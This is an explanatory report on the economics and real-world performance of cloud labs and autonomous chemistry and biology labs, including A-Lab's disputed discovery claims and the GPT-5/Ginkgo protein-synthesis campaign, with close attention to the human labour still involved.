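Much research never gets near these numbers. A biologist trying to find out how something works runs an experiment, looks at the result and changes the procedure. If each version lasts for 20 runs, those runs cost $600 by hand and $4,100 on the robot, and the next version may need much of the set-up again. In screening, by contrast, a lab that tests 10,000 compounds on the same cells changes the compound but not the protocol, so it can recover the cost of the set-up many times over.

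Automation engineers think many of the movements in an ordinary biology lab can be automated, given enough engineers. Setup may take a few hours for a familiar kind of protocol and weeks for an unfamiliar one, so they tend to sort protocols by how often a lab will repeat them. These are optimistic views from people who do automation for a living, and they apply best to work with liquids in standard plates.

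### What better software changes

Several companies are trying to reduce $F$. Synthace, founded in London in 2011, created a programming language for running the same protocol on liquid handlers from different manufacturers. Briefly Bio uses language models to turn a scientist's written procedure into a structured one, then checks that the equipment can physically carry it out. Tetsuwan Scientific's software works out the volumes, plate layout and robot movements after a scientist specifies the samples, controls and actions such as mixing or spinning.

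These programs could make automation worthwhile for the biologist who changes the protocol every 20 runs. With a one-hour set-up, the 20 runs on the robot would cost $200, a third of the cost by hand, instead of $4,100. Many protocols would become cheaper to run on a robot than by hand because a person or program could write the instructions faster, even if the robots became no more skilful.

The savings are limited because part of the set-up is physical trial and error. Software can propose how fast a machine should draw up a sticky liquid, but the lab may still have to try several speeds and measure what comes out, which uses up material and machine time. Faster programming also doesn't help when no available robot can do a step, such as scraping a damp solid off the wall of a flask. The protocol then has no robotic cost $r$ to put into the formula. A lab can have a person do that step,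 but the wages and the waiting add to the cost of every run.

Companies such as Medra and Zeon Systems are working on this second problem too, using cameras and machine learning to let robots detect and correct errors during a run, such as a pipette tip that has not attached properly. That would lower the cost of interventions and come closer to what a person at the bench does. A robot that could watch somebody perform an unfamiliar protocol and then repeat it would go much further, but still seems some way off.

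### How many cloud labs are there?

The number of cloud laboratories depends on whether a lab must accept outside customers to count as one. RAND, an American policy research organisation, catalogued 15 "cloud lab organizations" worldwide in 2025. Most of them appear to be internal platforms that companies built for their own scientists, so outsiders could not order experiments from them.

Some estimates are much higher. The writer Rob Reid said on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud labs, while warning that someone might use one to make a pathogen. Biosecurity researchers who share some of his worries have disputed the number. In early 2026 they could name only a few commercial services, chiefly Emerald and Ginkgo, and their lists sometimes still included Strateos.

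Loose use of the term "cloud lab" probably explains part of the gap. Arctoris and Adaptyv Bio, which tests proteins for clients, both call themselves cloud labs but do a narrower range of work and leave more of it to staff. The Bulletin discussed Synthace as a platform alongside Transcriptic, although Synthace mainly sells software for robots that its customers already own. Counting every automated lab, remote testing service and laboratory software company easily gives a total in the dozens, but the number of labs that let outside customers specify their own experiments is closer to a handful.

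Even these few are hard to start using. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Emerald and Ginkgo each have their own software for describing experiments. A new customer has to check that the instruments can do the work, write the protocol in that software and go through test runs with the company's staff. Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist, has said the process is more like starting a client relationship than opening an account and placing an order.

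### The case for sharing the machines

The break-even formula leaves out the price of the robot, which is the best argument for a central lab. *Automation is coming to life science*, by a bioengineer who blogs as erikaaldendeb, puts the cost of a liquid handler that moves droplets with sound at about $300,000, plus $30,000 a year for servicing. If the machine lasts ten years, it costs $60,000 a year, including servicing. The machine alone therefore costs $300 a run at a lab that does 200 runs a year and $3 a run at a central lab that does 20,000.

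University labs often fall at the expensive end of that range. Each machine has its own software, novices wear the machines out, and students tend to graduate soon after learning to use them. erikaaldendeb recalls a joke that the liquid handler in an academic lab is the box with the most dust on it. A central lab can employ permanent staff to run and repair the machines, and record every step for a customer who wasn't there.

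A lab that processes many orders at once can also save money by filling its sequencing machines and making its own enzymes and cells. By one estimate, these two measures cut the cost of making plasmids by more than half. Lower prices should attract more orders, which would allow further savings. Some people in the industry believe this cycle will eventually bring most laboratory work into a few very large cloud labs.

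Customers who share a robot split its price, but they share the cost of setting up a protocol only if many of them want the same one. A hundred customers with a hundred different protocols still need a hundred set-ups. Plasmidsaurus can spread the set-up cost because one procedure serves all its customers. A general cloud lab can do so only for its most popular techniques.

This leaves the general lab with an awkward market. A large drug company may run thousands of experiments a week, enough to keep its own robots busy, so it gains less from sharing them. A small academic group would gain a great deal, but it may not repeat any protocol often enough to justify the set-up. This reasoning fits Strateos's shift to customers' own sites well, but it fits Emerald's customers less well, since they include most of the largest drug companies. Emerald's customers may be paying for the range of instruments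 or for extra capacity at busy times, neither of which depends on repeating one protocol thousands of times.

In 2022 Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, funded a competition to help academic groups over this obstacle. The competition, which erikaaldendeb designed, would give winners three months to automate a method in Emerald's lab that already worked by hand, then nine months of further access. Outside the competition, a year's access to such a lab cost about $300,000 plus reagents, and no grants existed specifically to pay for it.

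The investment could be worthwhile if other groups reused the protocol. Researchers often struggle to repeat a method from another lab, and a stored program would let them run the original version on their own samples, beside the original controls. This would spread the set-up cost over a whole field. For now, this works only among customers of the same lab, because a program written for Emerald will not run at Ginkgo. If a cloud lab closes, its customers lose much of what they spent adapting their work to it. SAMPLE, an autonomous protein-engineering system, ran its experiments at Strateos.

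Some objections to cloud labs would remain even if runs were cheaper. Scientists sometimes notice things at the bench that nobody thought to measure, and an engineer building a new device needs it within reach. For these reasons erikaaldendeb, who strongly favours cloud labs, expects researchers to keep doing plenty of work by hand and to send out only the routine steps. Providers have objected that working only partly in the cloud "will never make financial sense", because the customer pays for both a subscription and a laboratory. That objection is reasonable for a start-up that could avoid building a lab, but it applies less to a university, which already has one.

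Drug companies may also get less from extra experiments than the robots' speed suggests. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and his colleagues have argued that how well a laboratory test predicts what will help patients matters more than how many compounds are screened. In their analysis, raising the correlation between test results and effects in patients from 0.5 to 0.6 can do more good than screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. Running a poor test faster therefore gains a company little, though cheap automation could help find better tests, for instance by running drugs with known effects in patients through many candidate tests.

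### Ginkgo's several businesses

Ginkgo, once one of Transcriptic's largest customers, now runs its own cloud lab. Its main automation product is a modular cart that holds an instrument, a robot arm and a section of track. The carts join into a line so that plates can travel between instruments, and a program called Catalyst schedules the work. Ginkgo acquired the original design when it bought Zymergen, another biotechnology company.

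It sells the carts to large drug and biotechnology companies, most of which already run enough experiments to justify the price. It also uses them in its own laboratory to produce data for clients who choose from a menu of services, much as they would at a contract research organisation. In 2026 it added a cloud lab where customers can specify their own experiments.

The experiment with OpenAI suited this equipment unusually well because it tested more than 36,000 mixtures with broadly the same protocol. A set-up cost of $4,000 would have added about 11 cents to each mixture, and a cost ten times as high would have added only $1.11. A customer who wants 20 runs of something new has far fewer runs over which to spread the set-up cost. In early 2026, Ginkgo's cloud lab still served only a small number of customers. Some people in the field believe the modular carts may make it cheaper to rearrange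 a line for a new protocol, but Ginkgo would have to show this with customers whose work changes from week to week.

Selling equipment gives Ginkgo an income while it looks for those customers, and drug companies that buy the carts help to pay for their development. Strateos did something similar from 2021, selling software for other people's labs while running its own, but it still closed. Ginkgo has the advantage of selling the machines as well as the software, but a drug company that installs a line of carts has less reason to send work to Ginkgo's lab.

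## What have autonomous chemistry and materials labs done, and what did people still do?

Most of the best-known self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science belong to universities and national laboratories. A single research group owns the machines and may run the same kind of experiment on them for months, so it can set up once and process hundreds of samples. Strateos's customers could not do that because they used many different protocols. The published results are hard to compare because each lab has its own task and its own way of working around its robots' limits.

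### Two early systems

In 2020 Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool introduced a "mobile robotic chemist", an arm on a wheeled base that drove between instruments in an ordinary laboratory. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes it as a free-roaming robot that automates the researcher's tasks. It searched for a mixture that would help a light-absorbing powder produce hydrogen from water. Over eight days it ran 688 experiments, and a form of Bayesian optimisation chose each batch from a space of ten variables. The best mixtures were about six times as active as the ones it started from.

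The robot carried the vials between separate stations that weighed the solids, dispensed the liquids, capped the vials, shone light on them and measured the gas. People had spent about two years building the system, and they also chose the candidate ingredients and filled the dispensers.

The Liverpool researchers later divided this kind of work among several robots. In *Modular, multi-robot integration of laboratories* (2024), Lunt and colleagues had three robots share a 12-step procedure, from growing crystals to measuring them with X-rays. In another Liverpool project, mobile robots moved between a synthesis machine and analytical instruments that chemists continued to use, so the group didn't have to buy a second set of instruments for the robots.

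Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko, Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published in December 2023, automated the planning of experiments by using the language model GPT-4 to look up reaction conditions, calculate volumes and write code for a liquid handler. The team asked it to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. Its first program used a wrong command for the heater, which it corrected after consulting the manual. Chemical analysis then found the expected product of each reaction. The researchers reported that they moved the plates between machines by hand but that nobody made any decisions for the software.

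Coscientist also wrote code in Emerald's programming language to order a chromatography run. The code was valid, but the run injected an air bubble along with the sample, which a chemist standing at the instrument might have noticed.

### How A-Lab makes a powder

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic solids such as oxides and phosphates. Chemists have long made such solids by grinding several powders together, baking them until their atoms rearrange, and checking what has formed. The process is hard to automate because powders differ in density, hardness and how well they flow, so a machine that pours one smoothly may clog with another.

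The steps below come from Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

| Step | Who or what acts |
|---|---|
| Load bottles holding 50 to 100 grams of each powder, and the empty vials, crucibles and mixing balls | Person |
| Weigh the powders into a plastic vial | Dispensing balance |
| Mix them with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls for nine minutes | Centrifuge mixer |
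| Transfer the slurry to a crucible and dry it | Automated pipette and dryer |
| Put up to eight crucibles in one of four furnaces, heat them and let them cool | Robot arm on a rail, and furnace |
| Grind the product by shaking it with a larger ball | Shaker |
| Tip the powder through a steel mesh onto a holder and flatten it with a plastic disc | Robot arm |
| Scan it with X-rays for eight minutes | Diffractometer |
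| Wash the used holders and refill the powders | Person |

The mesh and the disc show how work can be redesigned for simple machines. The robot turns a container upside down and presses, whereas a chemist would spread the powder with a spatula and judge the surface by eye.

People also chose the target compounds. Software searched a database of calculated materials for compounds that should be stable and were not recorded as already made. Further checks left 146 candidates, and the researchers picked those whose ingredients were easy to get. For each target, software proposed up to five recipes based on how similar compounds were made in a set of 33,343 published procedures.

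After baking, the lab has to work out what it has made. X-rays bounce off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a peak at an angle $\theta$ when

$$2d\sin\theta = \lambda,$$

where $d$ is the distance between layers and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Every crystal therefore gives a pattern of peaks that depends on its structure. A-Lab's software first guesses which compounds are present. It then adjusts a calculated pattern until it matches the measured one as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement, and estimates how much of each compound the sample contains. If the target makes up more than half, the lab counts it as a success and moves on.

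If not, a second program chooses another recipe. It assumes that solids react two at a time, and it avoids routes that stall at a very stable intermediate. For example, early recipes for the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced two simpler phosphates, which would release only 8 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom when they combined into the target. Another set of three ingredients formed a different intermediate, with 77 meV per atom left to release, and the final sample was 75 per cent target.

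In 17 days A-Lab tested 353 recipes, and about 30 per cent produced their targets. Szymanski and colleagues now count 36 successes among 57 targets. Thirty came from recipes modelled on the literature, and the second program found the other six. The researchers made two more by regrinding failed samples in a mortar and reheating them, or by using a hotter furnace. The lab's software could not trigger either step.

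### The claim and the critique

The team originally reported higher numbers, with 41 new compounds from 58 attempts, a success rate of 71 per cent (Chemistry World, 2024). "Novel" became the most disputed word in the title of the Nature paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media within days. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a compound-by-compound review. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

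Much of their case depends on compositional disorder. If a crystal contains equal numbers of magnesium and nickel atoms in equivalent positions, the two metals may alternate in a fixed order or be scattered among those positions at random. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered versions, because random arrangements are difficult to represent in the calculations. In a furnace, however, atoms of similar size and charge often mix. A-Lab could therefore aim for an unreported ordered compound, make the disordered version that chemists had known for decades, and record it as a discovery.

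X-ray diffraction can sometimes distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one. Ordering may add peaks to the pattern or change the heights of existing ones, but these changes can be too faint to see when the two metals scatter X-rays about equally. Leeman and colleagues argued that anyone claiming to have made the ordered version had to show evidence of the order, since the known disordered compound was the simpler explanation.

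They examined the 36 products that the 2023 paper had classed as clear successes, including the two made with human help. They found at least one problem in 35 of the products, and several problems in some.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
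| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

Five of the products were close relatives of Naples yellow, a lead pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Only the calcium iron phosphate from the example above had none of the four problems. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab group had first submitted its paper, so A-Lab made it without a recipe to copy.

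Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from the published graphs and said their own fits were not definitive, so their reading of any single compound is less certain. This uncertainty matters less for the 24 cases of missing order, because whoever claimed the new structure had to prove it.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He had "no doubt" that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new, which had to be right whoever did the analysis.

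### The correction

Nature published a correction in January 2026 (Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound mistakenly included in the software's training data, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then reviewed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the result. The software had reached the correct conclusion in 36 of the 40 cases. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could explain the patterns about as well. The success rate fell from 71 to 63 per cent.

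Dairaghi gives the error rate as 12 per cent, probably from dividing all five lost compounds by the original 41. The group found four of 40 compounds inconclusive, which is 10 per cent, and some of those four may yet be real.

Szymanski and colleagues also withdrew the suggestion that the materials were novel, explaining that they had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials" and added a long table to the supplement listing earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds. They did not say in the correction how many materials were new to science. The old figure still circulates, and *Materials Informatics* (2026) credits A-Lab with "forty odd" compounds.

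Szymanski and colleagues confirmed 36 products, while Leeman and colleagues found faults in nearly all of them, largely because the two groups were answering different questions. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if either its ordered or its disordered form appears in the sample. Leeman and colleagues asked whether the sample contained the predicted structure and whether that structure was new, so a known disordered compound that Szymanski and colleagues would count as a success does not meet their criteria.

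Nobody seriously disputes that A-Lab's robots did the physical work. They weighed, mixed, baked, ground and scanned hundreds of powders with little human help. Leeman and colleagues called it impressive that robots could take over such laborious steps and complete the whole cycle.

The software was less reliable at interpreting the results. It usually identified the main compound in a sample, which was enough to choose the next recipe but not to support a claim of discovery. People had to do the analysis needed for such a claim twice, first as critics and then in the reanalysis. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that until software can handle mixed sites, "a knowledgeable human is needed" to work out what a lab has made.

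The Berkeley group has since built a tool that better accounts for the ambiguity. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches through combinations of up to five compounds, refines the promising ones and keeps adding compounds as long as the fit improves enough. When several combinations explain the pattern, the program lists them all, and choosing between them takes an expert or a further measurement. This should prevent many of the original mistakes, though partly by giving work back to people.

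A-Lab's problems can also arise without robots. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a later project by Prein and colleagues that made 7 of 16 compounds from a database, six of which turned out to have been reported before. A chemist working by hand from the same list of predictions could make the same error, though more slowly.

### Who fixes A-Lab at night?

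Szymanski and colleagues put 2,455 samples through the A-Lab over a year and a half, and the supplement to their paper reports an average fault rate of about 3.9 per cent. Mechanical faults, such as an arm failing to pick something up, made up 89 per cent of these, and the rest were communication failures between devices. Broken crucibles destroyed about one sample in 200. The fault rate generally fell as the group learned what could go wrong.

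A fault pauses the task until a person steps in, while the other stations carry on. How often that happens depends on how one reads the 3.9 per cent. It seems to be an average for a single task, and the supplement names five tasks for each sample. The chance of a sample getting through all five without a fault would then be

$$0.961^5 \approx 0.82,$$

so nearly one sample in five would need help. At the pace of the 17-day run, about 21 samples a day, that is roughly four interventions a day. If the figure instead means the share of samples with a fault, it is closer to one a day. Either would be a light load for a graduate student, who can usually follow a prepared list of instructions for clearing the fault.

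The arrangement was much the same in June 2026. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a lab that runs past midnight with nobody in the room. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, a sleeping student gets an email and a message, logs in from bed, looks through the lab's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Some of these repairs are simple telerobotics, but someone presumably still has to go to the lab to deal with a spill or an empty bottle.

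One reason for the stoppages is that most laboratory robots do not check what they have done, whereas a person who misses a crucible notices at once and reaches for it again. Robots in most self-driving labs have no way to detect or correct errors as they happen, according to the abstract of *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) on the equipment maker Chemspeed's website.

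### A-Lab in a glovebox

The first A-Lab could make only materials that survive in air. Many battery materials do not, so the group built a second version inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet full of nitrogen that people reach into through rubber gloves. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for lithium compounds that conduct ions well enough to replace the liquid in a battery.

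Two robot arms weigh, mix, bake and grind the powders and prepare them for the X-ray instrument, which is outside the glovebox. A person seals each sample under plastic film before it goes to the instrument. The conductivity measurement, in which a press squeezes the powder between two steel rods, is also only partly automated. Fei and colleagues think full automation is feasible but chose this arrangement for cost, robustness and flexibility. Emerald's operators do much of their work for the same reasons.

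The language model GPT-5 chose the experiments through two programs. One looked for odd results, proposed an explanation and designed a test of it. The other looked for patterns and applied them to untried combinations of metals, later with help from Bayesian optimisation. The lab made 352 samples and tried 72 per cent of the 171 possible pairs of metals.

Fei and colleagues report that the share of samples with both good conductivity and high purity rose about fourfold, from 1.33 per cent (one sample) of the first 75 that the programs proposed to 5.33 per cent (four samples) of the last 75. If the programs had learned nothing and these five samples had fallen into the two batches at random, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than a third of the time. The campaign shows that a mostly robotic lab can handle hundreds of air-sensitive powders, but it is much weaker evidence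 that the language model got better at choosing them.

### Argonne, Pacific Northwest and newer results

Argonne National Laboratory built a self-driving lab called Polybot for work on polymers. In one project it made thin films of a plastic that conducts electricity. The quality of these films depends on how the solution is prepared, spread and dried. The software adjusted seven settings at once to increase conductivity and reduce defects, and it found recipes for films that averaged more than 4,500 siemens per centimetre, which is very high for a plastic. People chose the polymer, the seven settings and the range of each, and presumably kept the lab stocked with solutions.

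Another Argonne group gave its robots a deliberately easy task, mixing dyes until a camera detected a chosen colour, so that different labs could compare their systems on a standard problem. Ginsburg and colleagues, in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023), reported that the system mixed 128 colours in a little over eight hours and carried out 387 commands without human help. Dyes in water are about the easiest materials for a robot to handle, so these results are closer to an upper limit for the equipment than to a forecast for real chemistry.

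AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is closer to Coscientist. It turns a scientist's request in ordinary language into instructions for one commercial workstation, called Big Kahuna. Several language-model programs divide the work. One clarifies the request, another calculates the amounts, and others arrange the vials and set the heating, stirring and timing. The system then checks the finished protocol against a list of common errors. According to R&D World, the researchers tested 20 versions of the software ten times each on five experiments, ranging from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis across several plates.

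The final version always produced instructions that the machine could load for the first four experiments, but occasionally had trouble with the fifth. The physical robot fully executed two of the five. Loading shows only that the instructions are valid for the machine, and valid instructions can still specify steps that the hardware does badly or that make no chemical sense. Five experiments on one machine are too few to give a general success rate, and the researchers call the work a case study.

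An expert engineer who worked with AutoLabs got much better results than the software did alone. Non-experts who answered its questions got worse results than the software did alone. Even the expert missed some errors, including a forgotten command to stir, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unwanted delay that spoiled a timed experiment. A chemist would probably notice a vial that was not stirring at the bench more easily than a missing line among many on a screen.

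Newer announcements tend to emphasize speed. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) describes a lab that searched billions of possible recipes for tiny light-emitting crystals. No lab can make billions of samples in 12 hours, so the software must have ruled out nearly all the recipes untested. The 12 hours presumably exclude the time people spent building and stocking the lab.

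*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that every study should state whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. By that standard, the brightness of the crystals would be a measured property, which is easier to check than A-Lab's disputed claim to have made something new.

### How much faster are they?

In short campaigns, when a lab is at its busiest, the mobile robotic chemist averaged 86 experiments a day and A-Lab about 21. Over the year and a half covered by the fault record, A-Lab averaged between four and five samples a day, presumably because it spent much of that time idle or under repair.

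The slowest step usually limits throughput. In the glovebox lab, a round of heating averages 21 hours and two furnaces hold six samples each, so the lab can heat at most about 14 samples a day. Its 352 samples needed at least 26 days of heating. Robots that handled the powder twice as fast would have saved almost none of that time. More furnaces would increase throughput only until the 76 minutes of weighing, mixing and grinding per sample became the limit.

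A lab can also save time by needing fewer experiments. The acceleration factor measures this:

$$\text{AF} = \frac{n_{\text{reference}}}{n_{\text{algorithm}}},$$

where $n_{\text{algorithm}}$ is the number of experiments that the algorithm needs to reach a certain result and $n_{\text{reference}}$ is the number that some other method needs. Adesiji and colleagues collected the published values in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025) and found a median of 6. The factor tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust, because blind search gets lost more easily in a larger space.

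The other method is usually random search, which is a convenient reference because a computer can simulate it thousands of times on old data. But competent chemists don't choose experiments at random. Suppose random search needs 120 experiments to find a good recipe, an algorithm needs 20, and a chemist who knows the literature needs 25. The acceleration factor is 120 ÷ 20 = 6 against random search and 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 against the chemist. If the chemist needed 15, the algorithm would be slower.

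A-Lab compared its search program with a harder baseline, recipes modelled on the literature. Those recipes produced 30 successes, and the program added six more by working on targets for which they had failed or given poor yields. That gain is useful, but the first 30 successes also suggest how much a lab can achieve by copying what chemists already know.

The two kinds of saving multiply. If the algorithm in the example needs 20 experiments where the chemist needs 25, and the robot completes each in half the time, the whole search is 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 times as fast, with most of the gain coming from the robot.

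Larger speedup claims often measure something other than elapsed time. Burger and colleagues described their mobile robot as 1,000 times faster than manual work, but this figure compares the researcher's time. They estimated that one measurement by hand took a researcher half a day, so 1,000 would take 500 days, while preparing the robot to run 1,000 took half a day. At 86 experiments a day, the robot itself would need nearly 12 days to finish them, which makes it about 43 times as fast in elapsed time, before counting the two years it took to build.

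Sisson reports that A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. If the lab still ran at its 2023 pace of 21 samples a day, that would put a person at one sample every five days. Like the robots, a chemist can put eight crucibles in a furnace at once, so the figure probably overstates the robots' advantage unless the lab has become much faster since 2023.

None of these numbers measures how long a lab can be left alone. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science* (2024), Volk and Abolhasani recommend that labs report two running times. The unassisted time is how long the system runs before a person has to intervene, and the assisted time is how long it can keep running with people refilling and repairing it. A reactor with an ingredient that spoils after two days might run for two days unassisted and a month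 assisted.

Argonne's colour-mixing experiment ran for eight hours without human help. A-Lab's 17 days of "continuous operation" almost certainly involved people, since they refill its powders, wash its sample holders and clear its faults. A-Lab has one to four faults a day, so some part of it would typically stop within about a day if nobody answered the alerts. The steps that still need a person also limit how much faster machines can make the whole lab.

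## What have autonomous biology labs done, and what did people still do?

Biology robots often handle easier materials than A-Lab's powders. Many experiments with DNA, proteins and microbes need only small volumes of watery liquid, which suit liquid handlers and standard plates. The reactions often finish within a day, and a plate reader gives the result as a number that software can use. The best-known autonomous biology labs have mostly run experiments of this kind.

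### Writing data into DNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, works with DNA and RNA. It has more than 20 types of instrument, and its pipettes and robot arms can move a sample between any two of them. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an early version. Nature published the finished study on 4 November 2026, according to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026).

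A user types a request in ordinary language, and several language-model programs search the literature, check which chemicals are in stock, plan the experiment, write the code and run it. The team made the coding easier by describing each instrument as a few simple commands, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipette or "set temperature" and "start" for a heating block. With these descriptions, the software wrote working code instead of just a vague outline of a program. It also added a command to close the tubes before heating them, which keeps the liquid from evaporating.

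*刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Sina, describes several tasks from the published study. In the simplest, the robots ran a commercial test for African swine fever virus. They dissolved a freeze-dried powder, added the sample and a liquid that starts the reaction, then kept the mixture at 39 °C and measured its glow every five minutes. Wu and colleagues also ran the test by hand as a control and found statistically equivalent readings and the same diagnoses.

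Making DNA was harder. An enzyme adds one DNA letter to the end of a strand, along with a chemical block that stops it from adding more. A liquid then removes the block, and the cycle starts again. AutoDNA's software tried two washing solutions, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. It then tried a shorter reaction and stopped when the yield fell.

In the published version each step succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time on average, about as often as in earlier work by human experts. The team took the experts' figure from the literature, so the comparison doesn't show whether the robots got there faster or more cheaply. Small differences in this yield matter because the losses multiply. If each step succeeds with probability $y$, the share of strands that reach a length of $n$ letters without a failure is

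$$y^n.$$

Wu and colleagues tested their recipe on strands of eight letters. At a success rate of 97.8 per cent per letter, 84 per cent of strands that long come out correct, but only 33 per cent of 50-letter strands do. Data storage can tolerate many such failures because a sequencer reads many copies of each strand and software can compare them.

In its longest run, AutoDNA encoded digital data, made 78 strands of DNA to hold it, sequenced them and recovered the data exactly. The run took about 203.5 hours, or eight and a half days, and 11,382 hardware steps. The early version had needed 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps. People mainly cleared away waste at intervals and restocked chemicals and plastic supplies when the system alerted them. Without a count of those visits, it is hard to say how long the lab could run alone.

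The run was less varied than its number of steps suggests. Wu and colleagues count every command to an instrument as a step, and DNA synthesis repeats the same few commands for each base. If the run used 60 different commands, each would have occurred about 190 times on average.

AutoDNA still comes closer to general laboratory ability than the other systems in this section. The same equipment found a cancer mutation in a clinical sample and handled requests from three users at once. When one instrument was busy, the software rewrote its code to use another that could do the same job. Running similar experiments side by side also cut one search from about 24 hours to under 7. But all of this work was on nucleic acids, with instruments the team had chosen and connected for that purpose. James Zou, who studies biomedical data at Stanford University, wrote in a commentary that without standard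 connections between AI programs and instruments, every autonomous lab could become a custom engineering project.

### A cheaper protein from Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI and Ginkgo used a large cloud lab for a much narrower job: cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. Workers break open bacteria and keep the liquid inside, called lysate, which contains the machinery that builds proteins. They then add DNA for the protein they want, plus salts, sugars and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much has formed in each well by its brightness.

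In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each repeated in four wells. Robots dispensed the ingredients, kept the plate at 30 °C for about 20 hours and measured each well's glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch. The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, although the counts for the separate rounds add up to only 28,008. The better-known total of 36,000 includes about 100 plates outside those rounds. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives the duration as two months, which matches only the last three rounds.

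The baseline of $698 per gram came from a recipe that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford had published. Smith and colleagues used the same unit prices and calculated

$$\text{cost per gram} = \frac{\text{cost per litre of mixture}}{\text{grams of protein per litre}}.$$

A litre of Jewett's mixture cost $1,676 and made 2.4 grams of protein, or $698 per gram. A litre of the best new mixture made 3.04 grams at $422 per gram, which implies a cost of about $1,283 per litre. The new mixture therefore cost 23 per cent less per litre and yielded 27 per cent more protein.

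Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up over 90 per cent of the baseline's cost. Lysate fell from 30 to 25 per cent of the volume, and the DNA concentration fell by about two fifths. If the reported cost of the other ingredients applies to the best mixture, these two changes saved roughly $330 of the $390. But the robots normally added fixed amounts of both to every well, following a protocol written by Ginkgo's staff, so people probably chose these two cuts. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made more protein from less lysate.

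Staff also improved the lysate and redesigned the DNA after the third round. Performance jumped in the next round, but GPT-5 had meanwhile gained access to the internet, more data and Jewett's paper, and no experiment separated the effects of these changes. No human team or conventional optimisation program searched the same mixtures with the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on GPT-5.

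The $422 figure came from reactions that staff prepared by hand. After the fourth round, they remade some of the most promising mixtures in 2-millilitre tubes, where the liquid gets more oxygen than in the robots' usual plates. Jewett's lab had used the same type of tube, so the comparison was fair. In the robots' 384-well plates, the winning mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, which works out at about $4,400 per gram. Another recipe did better overall across the containers, making 0.72 grams per litre in the plates and costing $430 per gram in the tubes.

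The list of contributors shows how much work surrounded the robots. Some people appear in more than one row.

| Work | People credited |
|---|---|
| Writing the robots' protocols | 2 |
| Connecting GPT-5's designs to the lab's software | 4 |
| Making the DNA template | 7 |
| Preparing lysate | 8 |
| Preparing stock solutions | 5 |
| Loading and unloading the robots, and doing the manual experiments | 8 |
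| Monitoring the lab remotely | 6 |
| Giving software help during the runs | 5 |

Reshma Shetty, a founder of Ginkgo, was one of the eight loaders. Smith and colleagues say that human intervention was "primarily limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials. They do not report how many jams or repairs there were, though they list liquid-handling errors among the data given to GPT-5. Staff also had to solve a problem with the first plates, where wells meant to be identical gave very different results. After testing stock solutions by hand, they diluted some and changed others that were forming solid particles.

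A checking program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed. Only two of the 480 plates that went ahead had fundamental design flaws, partly because the program had already screened the designs. According to Scientific American, GPT-5 once specified a negative volume of water to make room for extra ingredients, and technicians ran the design anyway.

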